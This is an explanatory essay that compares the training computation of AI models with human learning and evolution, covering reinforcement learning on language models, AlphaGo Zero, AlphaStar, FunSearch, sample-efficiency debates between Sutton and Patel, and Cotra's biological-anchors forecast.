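
Imperfect knowledge of each step can be enough to make a search practical. Suppose pretraining has taught a model to pick the right option 80% of the time at each of the 20 steps. It then gets the whole procedure right with probability

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2%,

or about once in 87 attempts. At 90% per step it would succeed about once in eight attempts, and at 50% about once in a million. A model that guessed blindly would succeed once in 10^20.

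Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so it needs some successes to start from. In 64 attempts, the model that is right 80% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. The blind model would almost certainly have none, leaving training with nothing to reinforce.

Karpathy saw this happen at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It began by pressing keys and clicking more or less at random, and it received rewards too rarely to learn. He now thinks the project came far too early. Researchers have since trained such agents successfully by starting from a language model.

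DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, also depended on this head start. Its training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had already learned from a great deal of text. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey revised after the model came out, DeepSeek gave it no human examples of worked reasoning and based its rewards on fixed rules, such as whether an answer matched the known one or whether a program ran correctly.

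*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's share of correct answers on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. A summary of the later published version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives the final score as 77.9%. The model already answered about one question in six correctly before reinforcement learning began. After training, it mixed languages in its reasoning, which *DeepSeek-R1* traces to the base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to reason better without copying human solutions, but it provides very little evidence about learning without human text.

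Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model already knows. They often measure *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. Training made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

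*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that even practice on a single problem can improve mathematical reasoning considerably. One problem can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so the model must have had most of the ability before the training.

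Getting a problem right at least once in many attempts can overstate that ability, though. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a stronger claim by some researchers, that this kind of training can never take a model beyond its original range because it only strengthens choices the model already makes. But a language model gives almost every token some probability, so nearly any text is within its range given unlimited attempts, and the practical question is whether success takes a hundred attempts or 10^20.

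In one experiment, reinforcement learning taught a model to solve puzzles that it would probably not have solved otherwise in any reasonable number of attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the Manufactoria-HAS programming puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in several stages. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles before this training, it failed 12,800 times in a row, which suggests an average success rate below about one in 4,000. Training in stages is one way to provide the partial feedback that a single final score lacks.

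*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added new abilities only if pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining already covers standard mathematics and coding tests well, so reinforcement learning has little to add there. The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) appeared. Both sides start from models that learned from human text. Board games and video games allow a cleaner test because researchers can leave out the human data.

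### Go without human games

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing against itself. It was given only the rules and started with random moves. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Training then adjusted its network to predict the moves the simulations favoured and the winner of the game. DeepMind (2017) reported that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had learned partly from human games and defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

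The 100–0 score exaggerates the effect of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It played better than the self-taught program at first, but was losing to it within 24 hours. However, the network trained on human moves was not trained further through practice, so the test doesn't show whether practice works better with or without prior training on human moves.

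AlphaGo Master is more useful for that question. It used the same basic algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but with human data and hand-designed inputs. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. The hand-designed inputs and any difference in training could explain part of the margin, but human data wasn't necessary for very strong play.

Human data didn't save much time either. Silver and colleagues say that learning from scratch took just a few hours longer than learning from experts. In that time the program rediscovered several standard sequences of moves that professionals use in the corners of the board, and it later came to prefer previously unknown variations. They add that human data can limit the performance of a system that learns to imitate it.

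Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. A game between two equally weak players still has a winner, so even random games gave the program successes to learn from. Its opponent improved at the same rate, which kept the games at the right level of difficulty. Because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, the program could look ahead before each move and improve on its initial choice.

### StarCraft without human games

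StarCraft II gave the opposite result. At each step, DeepMind's AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible choices, compared with at most 362 in Go, and players can't see everything their opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why random exploration does badly here. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. Building and using aircraft well takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps, and building them without knowing how to use them makes the agent play worse, so it is unlikely to keep building them long enough to learn their value.

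Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human games helped in a simplified version of the training, with one map, one match-up and at most 10^10 steps.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

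On this scale, a player that never does anything is rated 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent is rated 418. Based on the ratings, the agent trained without human data would win less than a fifth of its games against that opponent.

Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points by itself, but penalizing the agent for departing from human play added another 380. Human games therefore gave the agent a good start and then kept steering its exploration toward useful kinds of play. In the full version, imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and further training put it above 99.8%.

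An agent learning StarCraft from scratch might still find the same strategies with far more than 10^10 steps or a better way of exploring. Human data saved a great deal of search in StarCraft because a new strategy usually makes play worse before it makes it better. In Go, ordinary practice led from random moves to expert play with few such obstacles, so human data could save much less search.

### Mutations from a language model

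Training on human text can also help an evolutionary search propose better changes. Most random changes to a computer program break it or do nothing useful, whereas a language model that has been trained on a lot of code can suggest sensible ones. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, announced in December 2023, uses a language model in this way. People write a test and the outline of a program. The language model is given some of the best versions so far and writes new ones, the computer scores them, and the best go into later prompts.

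FunSearch produced a program that constructs a set of 512 points on an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension, so that no three of the points lie on a line. The goal is to make the set as large as possible, and the previous record was 496 points.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change whole programs and uses stronger language models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when a method from 1969 is applied twice. The results got worse when its developers removed the evolutionary loop or relied only on a small language model, so both the repeated selection and the knowledge in the model contributed.

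FunSearch typically used millions of suggestions from its language model, and AlphaEvolve could work with thousands. AutoML-Zero, which searched by random mutation, tested at least 10^13 programs. The problems were too different for these numbers to measure the value of human text, and fewer trials do not always mean less computation. If a model with 10 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens per suggestion, each suggestion takes about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, while generating a random mutation takes almost none. The language model is most worthwhile when testing a candidate takes a lot of computation, or when useful changes are so rare that random mutation would hardly ever produce one.

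These systems also need results that a computer can score. This is often possible in mathematics and programming, but much of what people learn from one another has no such test.

### Agents that learn from earlier agents

Artificial agents can also build up a small culture. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* with three tasks, in which agents had to learn a sequence of digits by guessing, find the right order in which to visit goals on a 7 × 7 grid, or find a short route between cities whose positions were partly or wholly hidden.

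In one version of the experiment, each new agent starts untrained but can watch a trained agent from the previous generation do the same task. The chance of seeing the older agent falls steadily to zero, so the new agent has to do the task alone by the end. It is rewarded for doing the task, not for imitation.

Cook and colleagues required the last agent in a chain of *G* generations, each trained for *T* steps, to beat a single agent trained for the same total of *G* × *T* steps. On the digit task, agents that had learned from one earlier generation beat an agent trained for the equivalent of five generations. On the grid, the chain beat an agent trained for the equivalent of four generations.

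Some of this advantage came from starting again with new agents, not from learning from others. An agent that trains for a long time tends to settle too early on what it learned first, and a new agent avoids this. Resetting part of a single agent's network also helped, even without a teacher. Agents with both a teacher and resets did best, so inheritance also contributed.

In another version, the agents kept what they learned in a working memory instead of changing their parameters. Cook and colleagues first had them practise watching an artificial teacher that could see hidden information, and deliberately made it err at times. On the digit task, agents accumulated knowledge less well if the teacher had been too accurate, apparently because they relied on copying and explored too little. If the teacher had been too unreliable, they did not learn to make use of others. The grid task required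 a more accurate teacher, because finding and following another agent is harder than copying digits.

These tasks are tiny, and the agents had nothing like writing, so a learner needed a live demonstration. The experiment shows that inheritance can reduce the experience a learner needs even when nobody rewards imitation, but it doesn't show how large the reduction would be for anything resembling human knowledge.

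### The gap of fourteen orders of magnitude

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited this figure in September 2025, and Epoch AI still gave the same figure a year later. Estimates for other models are often little more than guesses. For example, Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is marked as speculative.

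Companies often keep secret how much computation they use for training, so larger runs may well exist. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the size of the largest run had grown at that rate since Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026. But growth has not been steady. Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception to OpenAI's usual pattern of using about 100 times more computation for each generation.

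| What the total covers | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, from birth to age 32 | 10^24 | 1/500 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| All humans who have ever lived | 10^35 | 200 million times |
| All animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 200 trillion times |

The earlier total for all humans is an upper bound on the brain activity behind culture. Counting only the act of writing gives a much lower figure. If a person writes one token per second with a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, writing 15 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 30 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

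Grok 4 used about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolutionary total of 10^41 FLOP. Human text doesn't account for the whole difference, because all the thinking that humans have ever done comes to only a millionth of that total, and leaving it out would barely change the total.

This argument treats the evolution of brains and the growth of culture as separate computations, which may understate what text provides. People with evolved brains wrote the text, so a model that learns to predict it may pick up ways of reasoning as well as facts, which would avoid some of the search that produced those brains. Nobody knows how much of the 10^41 FLOP this avoids.

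Gradient descent could account for up to nine orders of magnitude of the saving in computation, on the earlier rough estimate, but we can't separate its contribution from that of text. Text gives gradient descent an error to reduce at every token, which Karpathy's web agent lacked. Sarkar and colleagues' evolutionary search suggests that learning from text takes far more computation without gradients.

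It is hard to divide the credit between text and gradients because the amount each saves depends on which is added first. Suppose, as an invented example, that training takes 10^14 units of computation with neither, 10^12 with text alone, 10^13 with gradients alone, and one unit with both. Text saves two orders of magnitude if it is added first and 13 if it is added second, and neither figure is more correct.

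Some of the gap may not be a saving. The 10^41 FLOP includes animals that were never our ancestors, and the rough figure for our ancestors alone was 10^38. If the smaller figure is the right comparison, the gap shrinks by three orders of magnitude. Evolution also produced people who can control a body and learn unfamiliar work over years, and no one has shown that Grok 4 can do everything they can. If a system with all human abilities needed a thousand times as much training compute as Grok 4, the gap would shrink by another three orders of magnitude.

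People also designed the network and chose the training method, and the figure for Grok 4 leaves out the many experiments this took. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates what share of three companies' spending on computation for research and development went to the final runs behind their released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% for its competitor Z.ai. Total spending was therefore about four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The ratio in FLOP may be smaller, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

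These shares cast doubt on Pope's earlier guess that OpenAI had used less computation to tune GPT-4's design and training than to train the final model (*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*). The comparison isn't exact, since research spending covers much more than tuning one model.

AI companies can save on experiments by learning from each other, much as people do. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models to use in training its own. Denain and Wu think this might explain why MiniMax spent a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI did. However, Z.ai was also behind the leading companies, and its share was close to OpenAI's.

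Even a very generous allowance for experiments leaves most of the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Their median estimates add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Running all of them at full speed for a year would give

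6.1 × 10^6 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

This is far too high an estimate of the computation used for research, because much of the capacity serves customers and chips rarely run at full speed. Even so, it is only 400 times the figure for Grok 4, and using it would reduce the gap from about 14 orders of magnitude to just under 12.

The researchers' own thinking adds little computation. If 100,000 people had worked on machine learning for ten years, their brains would have performed about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. They also relied on mathematics and engineering from earlier generations, but the 10^35 FLOP for all humans already includes the computation behind that knowledge.

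## What might human text leave out?

Text records what people have discovered, but perhaps not the ability that let them discover it. If so, a model could learn a great deal from human writing and still be bad at discovering anything new. Part of the 14-order-of-magnitude gap between Grok 4 and the evolutionary total would then reflect an ability the model lacks rather than search that human text let it skip.

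### Learning from people or from the world

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks human text is the wrong starting point. He told Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that language models can predict what a person would say, but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

He wants an agent that learns from the results of its own actions, which requires a goal. In chess the goal is to win, but an agent can learn long before the game ends by continually estimating its chance of winning. If the estimate rises after it captures a piece, the rise serves as an immediate reward for the capture. The agent also builds a model of what follows from each action. It learns this model from everything it senses, so rewards provide only a small part of the information it learns from.

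In Sutton's view, text contains no goal of this kind, so nothing in it determines the right thing to say. Patel replied that each next token is a prediction that turns out right or wrong. Sutton answered that the token is only what the model should say, not what the world does in response. His distinction is clear for a conversation but less clear for a laboratory report, because a model has to predict how the experiment turned out to predict the report's last line. But the model can't choose an experiment to settle something it is unsure about.

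Sutton also argues from history that AI methods that rely on human knowledge do well at first, then lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He calls this the bitter lesson and expects the same to happen to language models. AlphaGo Zero's success without human games fits the pattern.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel replies that a starting point doesn't have to be permanent. He compares human text with fossil fuels, which will run out but got civilisation from water wheels to solar panels. Models that started from human text have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad through reinforcement learning, and he thinks reinforcement learning could not have achieved this without that start. Sutton had already argued that mathematics is not a general example, because a proof follows from its assumptions, whereas an agent has to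 learn about the physical world by observing it.

They also disagree about how children learn. Patel thinks children learn a lot by imitation. Sutton points out that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without copying anyone, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He accepts that people pass on skills such as seal hunting by imitation, but calls this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning." That may be true of the total amount an animal learns, but learning from others lets people do things they couldn't do otherwise, such as make semiconductors, which squirrels can't do, or survive in the Arctic. Franklin's crews died there, although they had the same kind of brain as the seal hunters who lived there.

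### A substitute for evolution

Comparing pretraining with evolution raises the same problem. Evolution, Patel told Karpathy, "gives us the algorithm to find the knowledge."

Karpathy agrees that evolution and pretraining differ. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in a great deal, and he doesn't know how the genome encodes it. He calls language models "ghosts" rather than animals because they are trained to imitate documents. When he described pretraining to Patel as a "crappy evolution", he was making a practical point: "we're not going to do evolution, because I don't know how to do that."

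His reply works only if pretraining produces some ability to learn as well as knowledge. The best evidence for this is *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from the text it is given while its parameters stay fixed. Karpathy described an experiment in which researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line. Given a new first number, the network could estimate the second, and its internal workings partly resembled gradient descent. He thinks language models may do something similar, but says nobody knows.

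Karpathy also suggested that when an animal's surroundings change unpredictably, selection can't build in the right behaviour, so it favours animals that learn during their lives. Human text varies in a similar way. Each document has its own names, notation and subject, so a model predicts better if it can adapt to the one it is reading. Training on text therefore rewards quick learning to some extent, but it doesn't require a model to keep learning for years as a person does.

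### What models learn from a child's share of words

Children become fluent with far less language than models receive. According to *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models can learn from less text than usual. Entrants train models of any design on either 10 million or 100 million words, which is closer to what a person might encounter in their first 13 years (The Transmitter, *The BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). The organisers then give the models a surprise test.

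Models can learn a good deal of grammar from this much text. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 competition had learned many *constructions*, patterns that pair a form with a meaning, such as "the more, the merrier". A model's design matters as well as its data, and Wilcox et al. (2025) recommend the LTG-BERT design as a good starting point for small models.

Models have more trouble with pragmatics, the way meaning depends on context. A study in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* found that models trained on fewer than 100 million tokens did better than those trained on fewer than 10 million, but worse than children or large language models.

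The training text also differs from what children hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first competition was suited to a child's development. A good result therefore shows that a model can learn from as much language as a child hears, but not necessarily from the same kind of language.

The 2026 BabyLM competition has added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. Its English tracks limit both the size of the training text and the total number of words a model sees, including repeats (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026).

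### Is there a million-fold gap?

The largest models are trained on far more text than BabyLM allows. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood. He says leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, "close to a million fold" more. His figures give a somewhat smaller ratio, since 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as many and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as many.

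The blog post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most comparisons of how much data models and people learn from are unfair, partly because children also learn from their senses. The ratio changes enormously depending on what counts as a person's data.

| What counts as a person's data | Amount | Text used to train a leading model, in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Language, to adulthood (Patel) | 200 million tokens | 50,000 to 500,000 times as much |
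| All senses, to adulthood (Patel) | tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | very roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much |
| Vision alone, to age 12 (*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*) | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | about a fifteenth as much |

The last row assumes that the million nerve fibres from one eye each carry about 10 bits a second, a rate based on measurements in guinea pigs. The second eye adds only 20%, because both eyes see much the same scene. Over 200 million waking seconds, the total is 2.4 × 10^15 bits, compared with 1.6 × 10^14 bits in 40 trillion tokens at about four bits each.

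People born blind are as intelligent as sighted people, which is a serious problem for this explanation. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, pointed this out in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, noting that vision probably makes up more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain. Patel makes the same argument, and adds that deaf people who rely on reading and sign language receive well under 200 million tokens of language. Visual data may help people learn, but they evidently don't need anything like 10^15 bits of it to become intelligent.

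Another possible explanation is the size of the brain, because larger models learn more from each token. Patel tests this with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the model's prediction error, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error due to limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. Suppose that engineers have divided a fixed amount of computation between size and data as efficiently as possible. The size term is then β/α times the data term. Even an infinitely large model, whose size term is zero, could reach the same total error with less data only by a factor of

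(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the study's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the factor is about 8.5, close to Patel's figure of ten. It would be larger for a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text, reaching about 300 if the model's size term were four times its data term. That is still far below 50,000, although nobody knows whether the formula holds so far outside the range of the original experiments.

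A better learning method might save more. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of how a game works and then practises partly inside that model. After the equivalent of two hours' play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. But on Private Eye, a game with rare rewards, it scored about 100, compared with nearly 70,000 for people. Byrnes objects that the comparison should include imagined practice, since a person replaying a game mentally is also spending time on it. Methods like this can reduce the amount of real experience needed, but they often use more computation.

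### Does evolution count as training?

Most comparisons between people and AI models treat a person as untrained at birth, like a new model. MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* quotes the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum's view that people are "intelligent from the start", at least at simple things. If evolution produced some of that intelligence, the computation it used should count as part of human training.

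An experiment by Dubey and colleagues, described in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, shows that how fast people learn a new task can depend heavily on what they already know. Players of a simple video game normally assume that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. When the researchers disguised the objects, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. Most of these changes had little effect on the researchers' AI agent, because it had never used such assumptions. The experiment doesn't separate assumptions people inherit from those they learn in childhood.

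Patel replies that the genome is far too small to contain anything like a pretrained model, which takes up terabytes. He gives the genome's size as 3 GB, but it can hold only about 750 MB, which strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution found good settings for learning and good internal goals, but that learning itself happens mainly during life.

However, the genome's 750 MB is more than the information in the language a person receives, which is about 100 MB for 200 million tokens at four bits each. Even the 49 MB of the genome under obvious purifying selection is about half as much as the language, although only part of it concerns the brain. Inherited information could therefore make a real difference to how a child learns from limited language, without containing any of the words.

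We can also infer little from the genome's small size about how much computation evolution needed to find its contents, because even a short sequence can take an enormous search to find. Evolution may therefore have contributed very little of the stored knowledge in a person's training but nearly all of the computation. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much computation as one human lifetime, which takes about 10^24 FLOP, but vastly less than the total for a person if we add Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for evolution.

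*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* treats evolution as an outer algorithm that edits an inner one, the brain. In a reply to Patel, oneill c accepts the million-fold gap but says it is "measuring the wrong loop". If pretraining corresponds to the outer algorithm, we should compare how fast people and pretrained models learn something new.

Patel thinks models also do badly on that comparison. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points to models that can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. Both observations can be true, because following instructions for an hour is easier than becoming reliably good at a job. Evolution's contribution can't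 explain why a pretrained model still needs so many examples to master a skill.

Driving is another example. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but has already spent 16 years learning how objects move. Patel says that even counting those years, people need a thousandth to a ten-thousandth as much data as Waymo and Tesla used. Byrnes notes that nobody can take a general learning program, let it explore virtual worlds for 18 simulated years, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The post's author attributes part of the difficulty to the car's computer. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters, while the brain has about 150 trillion synapses. This limit may explain some of the gap between these cars and human drivers, but it would not apply to a larger model in a data centre.

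Training on artificial data, without human text, may give a model some general, built-in ability to learn. Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict grids of cells that changed according to simple rules. Each sequence followed a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from what it had seen so far. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that this prepared the model for language better than ten times as many tokens of web text did, and made later training about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. This benefit is far too small to close the sample efficiency gap.

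### Learning on the job

Sutton thinks an agent must keep learning because the world is too big for anyone to teach it everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients want and how the company works. Ordinary language models don't update their parameters as they work, so they have to keep such information in their context or in notes.

A model stores far more data per token for text in its context than for text it was trained on, but only temporarily. Patel calculated that Llama 3 uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much as its parameters store for each token of training text. This ratio measures storage rather than useful knowledge, because a token usually contains only a few bits of information. Karpathy compared what a model remembers from training to a hazy memory of something read a year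 ago, and its context to working memory, which the model can use directly.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's parameters, but it provides little information when the only feedback is a final score. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel says a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and learn only about one bit from the result. An animal also learns from what it sees along the way. Researchers have told Patel that the simplest way of training a model on everything it observes works poorly. He suggests letting a model decide when to train itself on new information, though he doesn't know how well this would work.

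New training can also damage old knowledge, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" and thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The company wants to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continually on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, but it has not demonstrated one.

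Digital learners would have a large advantage over people because copies of an agent could start with a skill it had learned, instead of taking years to learn it themselves. Sutton told Patel that this sharing would matter more than learning from people. He also warned that an agent combining knowledge from many copies could absorb something that changed it in harmful ways.

Patel raised Pope's argument that AI training automatically gets the benefits of culture, because models can learn from each other and from the same text. Karpathy only partly agreed. He told Patel that models inherit human culture but had no real culture of their own, such as a book that one model writes for others to learn from.

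Continual learning also affects the comparison between human and AI computation. The 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime includes 32 years of learning from experience, while the figure for Grok 4 covers only its training. If a system had to learn each job after release, its total would have to include that learning too. But if copies could share what they learned, the computation used to learn each skill would be divided among all of them.

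### Retrieval, recombination and new problems

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat language models as agents. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare them with writing, libraries and markets. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the details. A language model similarly summarises a huge body of human writing, and people can use it to rearrange that writing in new ways. Someone who asks a model for help with a job application indirectly draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

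On this account, the summary depends on people who can observe the world, revise their beliefs and choose new goals. Farrell and colleagues write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They accept that an artificial system could have these abilities in principle, but they don't think larger language models will acquire them just from more data and computation.

Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes generative AI as a mechanical form of tradition that retrieves and combines familiar formulas, much as people often do. He quotes the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which dies with its owner, and intellect, the shared store of methods and symbols that intelligent people leave behind. Creating the alphabet took many acts of intelligence, but a child can use it without repeating them. By this distinction, training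 on text would give a model plenty of intellect but not necessarily intelligence.

This view can be tested. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data, and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to create unfamiliar situations by including rules that the test-taker has to work out. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* interprets rising scores on these tests as evidence that models with richer knowledge need fewer examples to learn a new pattern.

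But a new puzzle can still contain ideas that people have described many times, such as objects. A reader commenting on the same post argues that even abstract tests like these depend on assumptions people already have. Solving a puzzle in one session is also different from learning an unfamiliar job over several years.

Open problems are another test, because nobody has written down the answers. FunSearch's 512-point set and AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications were both new, so language models can contribute to discoveries, but people chose the problems and wrote the tests. Farrell and colleagues also expect models to find connections that no person has noticed, so new results alone don't refute their view. Their view would be harder to defend if systems regularly chose worthwhile questions, decided how to investigate them and learned from the results with little human direction.

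Even then, it can be hard to tell discovery from recall. Sutton told Patel that nobody really knows what information large models have already received. One way to avoid this problem would be to train a model only on old text and see whether it could make a later discovery. Summarizing Sutton's position in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel predicts that a model trained on data from 1900 could not come up with relativity. If it did, that would be strong evidence that human text can teach a model to discover things. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text existed in 1900 and the model might have had too little to learn from.

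## How have these estimates been used in AI forecasts?

Nobody knows whether training on human text gives a model everything that evolution gave people, so forecasters of transformative AI have to consider very different amounts of computation. Cotra's 2020 report combines six hypotheses about the amount needed. The largest is the evolutionary total of 10^41 FLOP, which she gave a weight of 10%.

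### From computation to a date

Cotra split the forecast into two questions: how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it.

Three of her hypotheses involve an ordinary neural network with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, running at about 10^16 FLOP/s. They differ in the *effective horizon length*, or horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The horizon is a few minutes at most for a model that answers customers' phone calls, because the calls are short, but it could be months or years for a model that has to learn new skills over several months.

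The total depends heavily on the horizon, which is how long each trial lasts. If the network needs one trial per parameter, training takes about 10^32 FLOP with 30-second trials and about 10^38 FLOP with year-long trials.

Cotra saw a long horizon as a cautious default and thought it 80% likely that this much computation or less would be enough. She gave a medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find shortcuts, such as breaking long tasks into parts. She also lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford. AlphaStar's training had used 10^23 FLOP without transforming the economy, so she ruled out anything below that and partly discounted amounts up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and less than 5% of the evolution hypothesis's.

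To get from an amount to a date, she projected three trends, which Epoch AI summarises as follows.

1. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
2. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given task every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the hypothesis.
3. After 2025, the budget for the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

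A simple calculation shows how these trends combine. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected a budget of about $1 billion in 2025. By then prices would have halved twice, and so would the computation a task needs, if algorithms improve at the same rate. The largest run would therefore be worth

10^9 dollars × 10^17 FLOP per dollar × 4 × 4 = 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

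by the standards of 2020. This figure then grows about 2.5-fold a year until around 2042, when the budget reaches 1% of GDP. After that, budgets grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and the total grows about 1.8-fold. The last column of the table shows when it reaches the median for each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|
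| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2027 |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 20% | 2037 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2040 |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2044 |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^37 | 15% | 2054 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2070 |
| None of these is enough | not estimated | 10% | not this century |

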